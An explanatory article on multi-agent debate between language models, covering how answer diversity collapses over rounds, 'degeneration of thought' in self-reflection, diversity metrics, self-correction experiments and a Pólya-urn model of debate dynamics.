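# Loss of diversity and degeneration of thought over rounds of debate between language models

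## What happens in a round of debate, and how diversity is measured

In multi-agent debate, several running copies of a language model, called agents, answer the same question, read each other's answers and reasoning, and revise their own. A vote or a judge then decides the result. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), the purpose is for agents to use their disagreements to refine their arguments and converge on correct conclusions. But agents can also converge on a wrong answer, or converge before any of them has examined the alternatives. A related failure occurs when a single model reviews its own work and cannot abandon its first answer. Whether either of these does harm depends on how the procedure runs and what the measures count.

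### Why copies of one model disagree

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The researcher's guide *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how the model computes a probability for every possible next token from the text so far, how those probabilities are used to draw one token at random, and how the model then runs again on the lengthened text. The random draw is called sampling. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, one different draw near the start can lead two copies of the same model to quite different lines of reasoning.

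Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. The software raises each token's probability $Q(x)$ to the power $1/t$, where $t$ is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the notation of *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025):

$$Q^{t}(x)=\frac{Q(x)^{1/t}}{\sum_i Q(x_i)^{1/t}}$$

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves them alone. At 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At 0 the likeliest token always wins, so identical copies with identical prompts ought to write identical answers. (In practice they may not: commercial services can return different text for the same question even at temperature 0, a problem that Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* takes up.)

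Debate between copies of one model needs this randomness, since agents that all write the same thing have nothing to discuss. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) uses a temperature of 0.4 for that reason. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) spreads its agents' temperatures evenly between 0.5 and 1. Designers can also create larger differences by giving each agent its own persona or mixing models from different companies. Papers call a group of copies of one model "homogeneous" and a mixed group "heterogeneous", though definitions vary. *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling* (2025) also counts a group as heterogeneous if its agents share a model but have very different instructions.

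### One debate, from first answers to vote

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a debate protocol for agents with equal roles that researchers still use in 2026. In round 0, each agent receives only the question and answers it. For round 1, a program copies the other agents' answers, including their reasoning, into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. All agents revise simultaneously using the previous round's answers, so no agent reads another's revision until the next round. The cycle can repeat several times, followed by a vote on the final answers.

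Their own example is a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, for a total of 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems. In round 0, one agent gets lost in trial and error and answers 225, while the other answers 595. In round 1, the first agent accepts the other's count of 140 rubies but mistakenly subtracts 35 from the emeralds and answers 560. The second agent keeps 595, and in round 2 both give that answer. The pair therefore had two distinct answers in rounds 0 and 1 and one in round 2. A user would want this loss of variety, because both agents ended with the correct answer.

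Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the procedure down formally. Agent $i$ gives an independent answer $y_{i,0}$ to the question $x$, and in each later round $t$ it produces

$$y_{i,t}=\mathcal{D}\left(x;\mathcal{R}_i^{(t)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{R}_i^{(t)}$ is the set of answers from round $t-1$ that the agent can read and $\mathcal{D}$ stands for one act of revision. After $T$ rounds a voting function returns the most frequent final answer. Setting $T=0$ gives a majority vote on the independent answers with no debate at all, which makes it the natural yardstick for everything that debate adds.

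Some papers call the independent answers round 1 rather than round 0. Du and colleagues do this in their illustration, and so do Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose three rounds are the independent answers and two revisions.

Depending on the design, the set $\mathcal{R}_i^{(t)}$ may hold every agent's answer or only a few neighbours' answers, or a central agent may combine them all. Some designs have no true round 0. In the arrangement that *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) describes as typical, one agent drafts a solution and the next either improves it or proposes another, so the agents never produce a full set of independent answers unless the designer forces them to. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, lists several ways to end a debate, including majority vote, a judge, and consensus in the sense that no agent objects, nearly always with a cap on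 the number of rounds. Votes need a rule for ties, and Bertalanič and Fortuna choose the tied answer whose supporters stated the highest total confidence.

### Two opposed debaters, and one model alone

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, assign two agents to opposing sides and a third to judge. The affirmative debater speaks first, and the negative debater, whose prompt says it disagrees, replies with its own reasons and answer. Each reads the whole debate so far before speaking. After every exchange, the judge decides whether either debater has given the correct solution. If so, the debate stops; if the judge has found none after three exchanges, it extracts a final answer from the transcript. The models ran at temperature 0, so their disagreement comes mostly from the assigned sides rather than from chance.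 This matters for comparisons with Du's protocol, where no agent is told to disagree and the agents can agree as soon as they read each other's answers.

(Both procedures differ from the debate that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to check powerful AI systems, in which a human assesses the arguments. Du and colleagues draw the contrast themselves.)

In self-reflection, or self-correction, a single model answers, reviews its answer and revises it, for a fixed number of turns or until it rates the result as satisfactory. Experimenters can also run it with a group of agents. Bertalanič and Fortuna give each of ten agents the same revision prompt as in their debates, but show it only its own previous answer, and take a vote at the end. Any difference between the results of such a group and those of a debating group must then come from the other agents' messages.

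### Staying put and moving together

Liang and colleagues coined the term "degeneration of thought" for an agent's inability to produce new ideas through self-reflection once it has established confidence in its answer, even if the answer is wrong. They illustrate it with a problem about how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle of three times its radius. The correct answer is four, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn to the tempting answer of three. The model reflecting alone checks its formula, finds no arithmetic errors, reports that it is confident and repeats "three".

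Diversity collapse happens to a group of agents. Over the rounds, their answers or lines of reasoning become fewer and less varied, until most or all of the agents share one. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call this "intra-session diversity decay" in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, and *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses "stance homogenization" in its title. Bertalanič and Fortuna use "consensus collapse" differently, to mean a vote that discards a correct answer some agent still holds.

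An agent whose thought has degenerated keeps its answer, whereas a group's answers can collapse into one only if some agents change theirs. If five agents each keep a different wrong answer, all five show degeneration of thought, but the group loses no diversity. One therefore measures degeneration by comparing an agent's answer with its own earlier answer, and collapse by comparing the agents' answers with each other in the same round.

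Loss of diversity can still lead to degeneration of thought. Once every agent has given the same answer, the next prompt contains only copies of that answer, and the group is in much the same position as a model reflecting alone. Using one name for both would hide a practical difference, because a stuck agent needs a reason to change its mind, while a collapsing group may need agents that change theirs less readily. *MAR* (2025), which uses several agents to improve self-reflection, keeps "degeneration of thought" in its original sense of one model repeating its flawed reasoning across retries.

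### Five agents and the letters A, B and C

In an invented example, five agents answer a multiple-choice question. In round 0 they answer A, A, B, C and A. They then read each other's responses, and in round 1 all five answer A.

Consensus strength is the share of agents that give the group's most frequent answer. It rises from 3/5 to 5/5.

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the options. With $p_k$ for the share of agents that give answer $k$, it is

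$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

In round 0, the agents' votes are split into shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so their entropy is 1.37 bits (0.44 + 0.46 + 0.46, with each term rounded). In round 1, the entropy is 0 because the agents are unanimous. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) sorts questions by the entropy of the agents' votes.

Pairwise disagreement is the share of all pairs of agents whose answers differ. Five agents form ten pairs. In round 0, the three agents that answered A form three matching pairs, and the other seven pairs differ, so disagreement is 7/10. In round 1 it is 0.

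These three measures usually move together, but they are not interchangeable, because consensus strength does not depend on how the minority's answers are divided. If the agents had begun with A, A, A, B, B, consensus strength would still have been 0.6, but entropy would have been 0.97 bits and pairwise disagreement 0.6.

Unlike these three, oracle accuracy depends on which answer is right. It is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer, whether or not the group chooses it. For a single question, it is 1 or 0.

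| Measure | Round 0: A, A, B, C, A | Round 1: A, A, A, A, A |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus strength | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Entropy | 1.37 bits | 0 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 0.7 | 0 |
| Answer by majority vote | A | A |
| Oracle accuracy if A is right | 1 | 1 |
| Oracle accuracy if B is right | 1 | 0 |
| Share of agents correct if A is right | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Share of agents correct if B is right | 0.2 | 0 |

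If B was right, the debate removed the only correct answer in the group. A score based on the vote alone would miss this loss, because A wins in both rounds. A better way of choosing among the five answers could have picked B in round 0, but not in round 1, when B is gone. This is why *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) stresses varied first answers, which raise the chance that at least one is correct.

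Bertalanič and Fortuna also report the oracle gap, which is oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the vote. The gap can shrink because the group has lost the correct answer. If B is right in the example, the gap falls from 1 to 0 because no agent still holds B. They also track individual agents with a vulnerability rate (the probability that a correct agent turns wrong in the next round) and a recovery rate (the probability that a wrong agent turns correct). If B is right, the one correct agent turns wrong and none of the four others recovers. If A is right, both dissenters recover and no correct agent turns wrong.

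*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measures agreement and correctness separately across a set of questions. The consensus rate is the share of initially disputed questions on which all agents end in agreement. The consensus correctness rate is the share of those agreements that are correct. A procedure can have a high consensus rate and a low consensus correctness rate. Both rates exclude questions on which all agents agreed from the start, so those questions can't inflate either figure.

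Essays, stories and research ideas have no answer letters to count. For these, Self-BLEU measures how many short word sequences a text shares with the other texts in its set. A high score means the texts are alike, so papers usually report one minus Self-BLEU as diversity. Distance between embeddings compares meaning. A separate model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get lists that point in similar directions. Nguyen and colleagues summarize these similarities with the Vendi Score, which ranges from 1 if all the texts are identical to the number of texts if all are fully distinct. The score is roughly the effective number of different answers. For the five agents, it would fall from about 2.6 to 1 if matching letters are treated as identical and different letters as fully distinct.

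Text measures and answer measures can give different results. If five agents all choose A for five different reasons, the entropy of their answers is zero even though their reasoning varies. However, a paraphrase can lower Self-BLEU without adding an idea.

### When agreement is a fault

On a question with one right answer, a loss of diversity is a problem only if accuracy does not rise with it, and measuring diversity alone cannot show whether accuracy has risen. *The Deliberative Illusion* objects that earlier work on debate assumed that consistent answers are correct. Open-ended tasks need a different test, because sameness is a drawback even when each answer is good. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for story ideas several times and wants different ones. They therefore distinguish diversity among the agents within one debate from diversity among the final outputs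 of separate debates.

"Rise" also needs a baseline. If A is right in the example, the share of correct agents climbs from 0.6 to 1.0, but the group gains nothing, because a vote in round 0 would already have returned A. A debate changes the accuracy of the vote only when it switches the majority from a wrong answer to the right one (a helpful switch) or from the right answer to a wrong one (a harmful switch). Twelve helpful and nine harmful switches in a hundred questions would raise accuracy by three percentage points, regardless of how much the agents had come to agree.

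## Tests of one model reflecting on its own answer

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) introduced the term "degeneration of thought" as a criticism of self-reflection and proposed a two-sided debate as the remedy. The paper's main model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is long out of date, but researchers still use the term and often the paper's explanation, which later experiments support only in part.

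### The experiments of 2023

Liang and colleagues suggest three reasons why a confident model would be unable to find new ideas by reflecting. Biases learned in pretraining may distort its assessment of its own work. The model may be rigid, meaning that it resists changing an answer. It also gets no outside feedback on what it missed. In support, they cite a philosophical article on whether reflection leads to wise choices and a study of how interdisciplinary experts reflect. Bias and rigidity therefore began as analogies with people, and nobody had yet shown that they apply to language models.

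Their rolling-circle problem shows how a review can pass over a mistake. If the small circle A has radius $r$ and the large circle B has radius $3r$, the model divides the circumference of B by the circumference of A:

$$\frac{2\pi\cdot 3r}{2\pi r}=3$$

That would be right for a straight track as long as B's circumference. On a round track, the centre of A travels along a circle of radius $3r+r=4r$. A circle that rolls without slipping turns once each time its centre covers a distance equal to its own circumference, so the number of turns is

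$$\frac{2\pi\cdot 4r}{2\pi r}=4$$

When the model reflects, it checks its formula and calculation, which are correct. Its mistake is in what it chose to divide, and it doesn't question that choice. In the debate, the negative debater objects that A also makes one turn by going around B, and the judge accepts four as the answer.

Liang and colleagues measured disagreement in debate and in self-reflection, making each run for five rounds before giving an answer. They scored each pair of adjacent turns by hand, with 1 for disagreement and 0 for agreement. In a debate the score compares the two debaters, and in self-reflection it compares the model with itself one round earlier. Self-reflection scored low, and they concluded that the model sticks to its wrong answers.

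They also tested accuracy on 200 arithmetic questions written so that the obvious answer is usually wrong. In one, the task is to find the average speed of a walker who climbs a hill at 1 metre per second and descends at 3. The answer is 1.5, not the obvious 2, because the climb takes three times as long as the descent.

| Method | Accuracy | Questions right, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, direct answer | 26.0% | 52 |
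| With step-by-step reasoning | 28.0% | 56 |
| With self-reflection | 27.5% | 55 |
| With a majority vote over several answers | 29.5% | 59 |
| With debate | 37.0% | 74 |
| GPT-4 alone | 51.0% | 102 |

Reflection answered three more questions correctly than the direct answer did, and debate answered 22 more. Debate's lead over voting was 7.5 percentage points, but this lead is uncertain because a gap between methods on 200 questions has a standard error of nearly five points, if the two sets of results are treated as independent. Still, debate also came first and reflection second on five more standard sets of mathematics and symbolic reasoning questions. On grade-school word problems, for instance, step-by-step reasoning scored 70.2%, reflection 70.8% and debate 73.8%.

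The other main test was translating Chinese sentences that are misleading when read literally. One means "destroy a division of the enemy", but its verb literally means "eat up". GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 both translated it as "eat up an enemy division", and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so again after reflection, but the debate produced "eliminate". Human annotators found errors of this kind in 29.0% of translations after reflection and 24.8% after debate. Liang and colleagues also computed a diversity score, 100 minus the Self-BLEU similarity of two translations. It was 19.3 for reflection and 49.7 for debate.

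### How much disagreement came from the prompt

The diversity scores for reflection and debate compare different kinds of translation pairs. For reflection, the pair is the model's first attempt and its revision. For debate, it is the affirmative debater's translation and the negative debater's, and the negative debater is told to disagree. That instruction therefore produces much of debate's score of 49.7, and the same is true of the five-round disagreement scores. A fair comparison would include a model reflecting alone that is told to disagree with its previous answer, to show whether the second agent matters or only the instruction.

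Liang and colleagues changed how much debaters disagreed by testing four versions of the instruction, from a demand for full consensus on every point to a ban on any consensus. Good translations required some disagreement, but the ban, under which the debaters disagreed 98.8% of the time, did not produce the best ones. The researchers suspected that debaters who must always disagree end up trying to win. Their default wording says only that full agreement is not necessary.

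More rounds did not help either. For most sentences, the judge ended the debate after one exchange. When the researchers instead made the judge extract an answer after a fixed number of exchanges, quality on an automatic metric was highest after the first, but still lower than when the judge could choose when to stop. Adding debaters also lowered human ratings, from 3.69 out of 5 with two to 3.49 with four. Liang and colleagues attributed this to transcripts too long for the models to keep track of.

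The accuracy gain is harder to dismiss, because telling an agent to disagree does not guarantee a correct answer. But the choice of questions favoured this instruction. GPT-3.5-Turbo got 74% of the arithmetic questions wrong at the first attempt, so the answer being challenged was usually wrong. On questions that a model mostly gets right, the same instruction puts correct answers at risk. The gain on ordinary word problems was much smaller, but it suggests that this risk did not outweigh the benefit there.

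Low disagreement in reflection is hard to interpret, because a model scores 0 whether it keeps a correct answer or a wrong one. The models also ran at temperature 0, so a model will tend to repeat its answer if the prompt contains nothing new, however confident or unsure it is. The disagreement score therefore can't separate rigidity from consistency. That would require measuring how often a model changes its right answers and how often it changes its wrong ones. Liang and colleagues also did not measure confidence, on which their definition of degeneration of thought depends, except where a model stated it in its reflection.

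### Correct answers lost to self-correction

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) split the answers into right and wrong. Earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on the answer key. The experimenters checked each answer and stopped as soon as it was right, so the model could not change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under those conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

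Huang and colleagues then tested the model without the answer key. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its context, for up to two rounds. They call this intrinsic self-correction.

| Model and test | First answer | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
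| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

These results show that models can abandon their first answers. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 37.7 points on CommonSenseQA, so it must have abandoned correct answers on at least 37.7% of all the questions. On GSM8K it kept 74.7% of its answers, but its changes were more likely to turn a right answer wrong than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot properly judge whether their reasoning is correct. A model with that weakness may keep wrong answers or abandon right ones, and the prompt strongly affects which it does. CommonSenseQA offers several plausible options, and the researchers suspect that asking the model to look for problems nudges it towards another one. A milder request to verify the answer and explain lowered GPT-4-Turbo's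 GSM8K score by only half a point, while the default wording lowered it by 3.5 points in the first round.

Self-correction can also appear to help because the first prompt described the task incompletely. In a writing task where the text had to include a list of given concepts, self-correction had earlier seemed to raise scores from 44.0% to 67.0%. That gain came from giving the model the full requirements only after its first answer. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements more fully in the initial instruction, a single call scored 81.8%, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1%.

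Huang and colleagues also compared debate with voting using the same number of responses. They ran Du's protocol with three copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. The three first answers and one round of revisions make six responses per question, and a second round makes nine.

| Responses per question | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (round 1) |
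| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (round 2) |

Debate clearly improved on a single response, which scored 76.7%. But a vote on three answers produced most of that improvement, and with nine responses debate scored 5.2 points lower than voting. The second round of debate added nothing, whereas voting benefits from every new independent answer. The comparison does not settle whether voting also beats Liang's design, because Du's agents, unlike Liang's, are not told to disagree. It does show that comparing debate with one reflecting model is a weak test, because almost any use of extra responses beats reflection.

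### Models that mark their own revisions

A model that revises repeatedly also has to decide whether each revision is an improvement. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how well six models do this over ten steps of refinement. At each step, the model criticised its last output, rewrote it, and kept the new version only if it gave that version a better score. Self-bias is the average amount by which the model's score $\hat\theta_i$ for output $i$ exceeds its true quality $\theta_i$:

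$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

Translation scores run from −25 to 0, which is a perfect text, with one point deducted for each minor error and five for each major one. An automatic metric, rescaled to match human ratings, mostly served as the estimate of true quality.

One example is a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that once had diabetes and no longer do. GPT-4 first translated it as describing four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes, which gets the age, the number and the direction of the change wrong. A human rater and GPT-4 itself both scored this translation at −11. The first revision replaced "At this point" with "Currently" and "without diabetes" with "healthy". The human score went to −12 and GPT-4's to −10. The second revision began with "Presently" and called the rats "non-diabetic". The human score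 returned to −11, but GPT-4 gave its translation 0, a perfect mark. A measure of word overlap would register some variety across the three versions, but they all misread the sentence in the same way.

A graduate student rated 50 Yoruba translations per model before refinement and after ten steps, and found no measurable improvement in quality. Meanwhile, self-bias rose from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini, and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of this growth follows from the procedure. If a model's scores are noisy and it keeps only versions that it scores higher, it will keep some that scored high by chance, and the gap between score and quality will widen even if the model doesn't favor its own work. A preference for its own work is therefore unlikely to explain all of the growth, though the problem is still real for anyone who uses such a loop.

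Refinement did make the texts more fluent. In a task that required about 30 given concepts in one text, GPT-3.5-Turbo included all of them in about 2% of cases at first and 20% by about the fifth step, after which it stopped improving. Missing words are easy to spot, and as in Huang's experiments, reflection works best where the model can check its output against something definite. Xu and colleagues also found that accurate outside feedback reduced the bias.

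### Reasoning models after their first answer

These tests all involve models that reflect because a prompt asks them to. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, are trained with rewards for correct results to write a long chain of thought before they reply. In many passages of these chains, the model keeps checking an answer it has already reached, which might suggest that training has fixed the problem.

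In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 such chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A separate model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of its marks. The text between consecutive candidates counts as a reflection. More than 90% of reflections kept the same answer or followed a correct answer with another correct one. Usually, less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

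The 90% figure is ambiguous in the same way as Liang's disagreement score. These models solve many of the problems on the first try, and a model should confirm a correct answer. A better measure is the probability that a right candidate follows a wrong one. Kang and colleagues report that this is between 3.6% and 5.9% for two small models they trained on other models' chains. That is low, but it applies to a single step, and a chain may contain several.

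Reflection after a first answer is wasteful, but another of their experiments suggests that it still helps somewhat. They cut off the reasoning chains of Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, as soon as a detector found a candidate answer. Average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. The full chain therefore corrected a net fifth of the 19.1% of questions that the model got wrong when it was cut off, though this is approximate because the detector makes mistakes.

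Training seems to improve a model's first answer far more than its ability to revise that answer. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on reasoning chains cut after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher with the longer chains, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and 0.3 from reflection. Training on chains that correct a wrong answer worked no better than training on chains that only confirm a right one. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. It improved the first answers of two models by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the gains from reflection were 0.3 and 0.1 points.

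Kang and colleagues' definition leaves out any rethinking a reasoning model does before it writes down its first answer. If the model tries an approach, finds a contradiction and starts again, they count all of that as part of the first try. Their results therefore concern models that have already reached an answer, which is the situation Liang described, and do not show that reasoning models are rigid in general.

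An open task gives a model more ways to go wrong again than a mathematics problem, which has one right answer. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to supply new puzzles for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test of short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. (If a bat and a ball cost 1.10 dollars together and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, although most people think of 10.) Three models graded whether the puzzles were clear, valid and not copied from existing test items. When a puzzle failed, the model that supplied it reflected on the failure and tried again.

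The share of valid puzzles rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It could not have fallen, because only failed puzzles were retried and the final score includes those that had already passed. A plain retry did about as well as two of the three kinds of written reflection, so much of the gain seems to come from having a second attempt. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as before 85.4% of the time. Chance alone would produce 74.7%, because a few kinds of error are so common, so only the excess of about 11 points needs another explanation, such as a fixed idea. Models marketed for their reasoning showed no advantage.

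One case from Weatherhead and colleagues closely resembles the original description of degeneration of thought. The reasoning model o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area. It falsely wrote that the riddle was not part of the test. On its second attempt, it gave the same justification and submitted the same riddle.

### A comparison with people

People's results on the same task can show whether any of this is specific to language models. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models and a group of crowdworkers the same questions twice, showing them an earlier answer the second time. In one task, MalAlgoQA, participants choose which of four written rationales explains a given answer to a mathematics question. In another, they give a rating from 1 to 10 that matches a film review.

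On MalAlgoQA, the average person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started with nearly equal scores, 83.0% and 82.9%. After revision, people averaged 88.0% and Claude scored 81.5%. On the film reviews, people's mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00, while all five models got worse. The film review comparison is less even, because people started with larger errors than any of the models and had more room to improve.

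Tao and colleagues' most useful control was to have each model answer the questions a second time without seeing its first answer. They repeated both reflection and re-answering ten times. If reflection works, it should beat re-answering. On MalAlgoQA, reflection made no statistically detectable difference for four models, and Claude did slightly worse with it. Tao and colleagues call this re-generation, since the model might as well have started over. On the film reviews, reflection was worse than re-answering for every model. They call that pattern flattening, because they think the ratings drift towards the model's usual ones, though they accept that other explanations are possible. On a third task, about the order of events in time, they report no significant gain for any model in the text, but their table shows one for Claude, from 53.0% to 54.8%.

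To put the tasks on one scale, they express the effect of a revision in bits. If $p_1$ is the share of runs that give the correct answer before revision and $p_2$ the share afterwards, the gain is

$$\Delta I=\log_2 p_2-\log_2 p_1$$

so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a loss of one bit. As they acknowledge, this restates accuracy and adds no independent evidence. They also offer an explanation in the same terms: a model's first answer is made from the question, so looking at it again brings in no new information about the truth, and revision without outside information cannot reduce uncertainty. This proves too much. The crowdworkers had nothing beyond the question and an earlier answer either, and they improved. A second look can help a reasoner who did not get everything out of the question the first time, even though no information has come in. What the experiment shows is that these models,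 with these prompts, did not make use of the chance.

The wording of the prompts also affects the results here. The prompts present the earlier answer as "another annotator's" and ask the annotator to agree or disagree with it. When Tao and colleagues asked for a change only if the model could name a specific error, the models revised film ratings much less often, and their accuracy still fell, but by less.

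### How much of the 2023 claim still holds

Unaided reflection has consistently had a low success rate in models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. In Tao's tests, GPT-5.2 scored 84.2% on MalAlgoQA before revision and 83.1% after it. Repeating the reflection doesn't help, since over five successive passes the gain vanished after the first revision. Exceptions such as Qwen3-8B, which corrected a fifth of its wrong answers, make the word "unable" in Liang's definition too strong.

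Rigidity is a weaker explanation. Tao and colleagues measured separately how often each model changed right and wrong answers, which the disagreement score does not do. On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers at roughly 3 to 21 times the rate of right ones, so they could evidently detect some of their errors. On the film ratings, the models had almost no such ability, with a ratio between 0.9 and 1.6. Accuracy can stay flat even when a model is much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose a model has 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and changes three of the right and six of the wrong. It is eight times as likely to change a wrong answer, but if only half of those six changes are to the right option, it ends up with 80 right answers again.

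In a further experiment, the researchers told the model whether its answer was right or wrong, so it did not have to find the error itself, but they did not reveal the right answer. With four options, a model that rules out its first choice and guesses blindly would correct 33.3% of its errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 37.2%. GPT-4o was at chance, with 33.4%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 corrected only about 17%. This is the best evidence for something like degeneration of thought, because the weaker models did worse than a blind guess even after being told they were wrong. They may have repeated the same answer or moved to another wrong option for similar reasons.

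The replication in *MAR* is consistent with this. GPT-3.5 tried 100 hard questions up to five times each. After each failure, it was told that its answer was wrong and wrote a reflection before trying again. The reflections kept repeating the original misconception, and in programming tasks the model made the same off-by-one errors again. Accuracy still rose from 32% to 44%, but some of that gain would have occurred even with useless reflections, because the model kept its correct answers and retried only the wrong ones.

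Of Liang's three causes, the lack of outside feedback has the most support. Shared bias is also plausible. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, argue on theoretical grounds that a critic will have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the answer if the two have the same parameters. But that argument applies equally to a second copy of the model in a debate. When Tao and colleagues let GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 revise after reading each other's answers, a model improved only if the other model was stronger, and only in the first revision.

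## Mathematical models of repeated debate

A second copy of a model can correct the first only if the two make different mistakes. In a vote, the benefit of those differences is simple to calculate.

### Why a vote needs different mistakes

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and three agents answer it independently, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three agents are right or exactly two are:

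$$0.6^3+3\times 0.6^2\times 0.4=0.216+0.432=0.648$$

If three agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If two of the agents instead copy the third, each is still right 60% of the time, but all three are right or wrong together, so the vote is also right only 60% of the time. The average accuracy of individual agents is the same in both cases, so measuring it would not reveal the loss.

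Copying one member lowers the accuracy of a majority vote more in larger groups. If each agent has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 68.3% of the time with five independent agents and about 98% with 101, but a group of any size that copies one member stays at 60%. Copying helps if the agents are usually wrong. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three independent agents is right 35.2% of the time, and copying one of them would raise that to 40%.

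Choi and colleagues prove that, with more than two options, the chance of a correct vote approaches certainty as the group grows if the right answer is the most likely one, even if its probability is no more than one half. Their guarantee applies only to groups of more than $K/\Delta^2$ agents, where $K$ is the number of options and $\Delta$ is the right answer's lead in probability over the second most likely answer. For two answers at 60% and 40%, this threshold is 50 agents.

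Real agents usually fall somewhere between independence and copying. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express this as an effective number of voters. If $N$ agents vote and $\rho$ is the highest correlation between any two agents' votes for the same option, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

The effective number of independent votes falls from $N$ when the votes are uncorrelated to one when they are perfectly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more agents cannot raise this number above 2.

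### Agents that count answers

Choi and colleagues' model describes how such correlation could arise over rounds of debate. Each agent gives every possible answer a positive weight, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. If an agent gives the right answer a weight of 3 and the only wrong answer a weight of 2, its belief in the right answer is 0.6.

To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. It then draws its answer using those probabilities. Averaged over both draws, the chance of each answer equals the agent's belief in it. The total weight affects only the first draw, where a larger weight keeps the drawn probabilities closer to the belief.

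In the next round, the agent counts the answers it can read, including its own, and adds the counts to its weights. With $\alpha_{i,t}$ for agent $i$'s weights in round $t$ and $c_{i,t}$ for the counts, the rule is

$$\alpha_{i,t}=\alpha_{i,t-1}+c_{i,t}$$

Choi and colleagues compare repeated debate to a Pólya urn, from which one draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. Early draws can give one colour a large majority, but a colour's chance of being drawn depends only on its current share.

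Their theorem is that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value in the next round equals its value now. The proof takes one line. Let the agent have total weight $S$ and belief $p$ in the right answer, and let it read $n$ answers. If the authors of those answers have an average belief of $p$ too, the expected number of right answers is $np$, and the agent's expected new belief is

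$$\frac{pS+np}{S+n}=p$$

The condition on the average belief is essential. It holds if all agents start with the same weights and read every answer, as in a same-model group under Du's protocol. It also holds if the agents form separate groups of this kind, or if each agent reads only its own answers.

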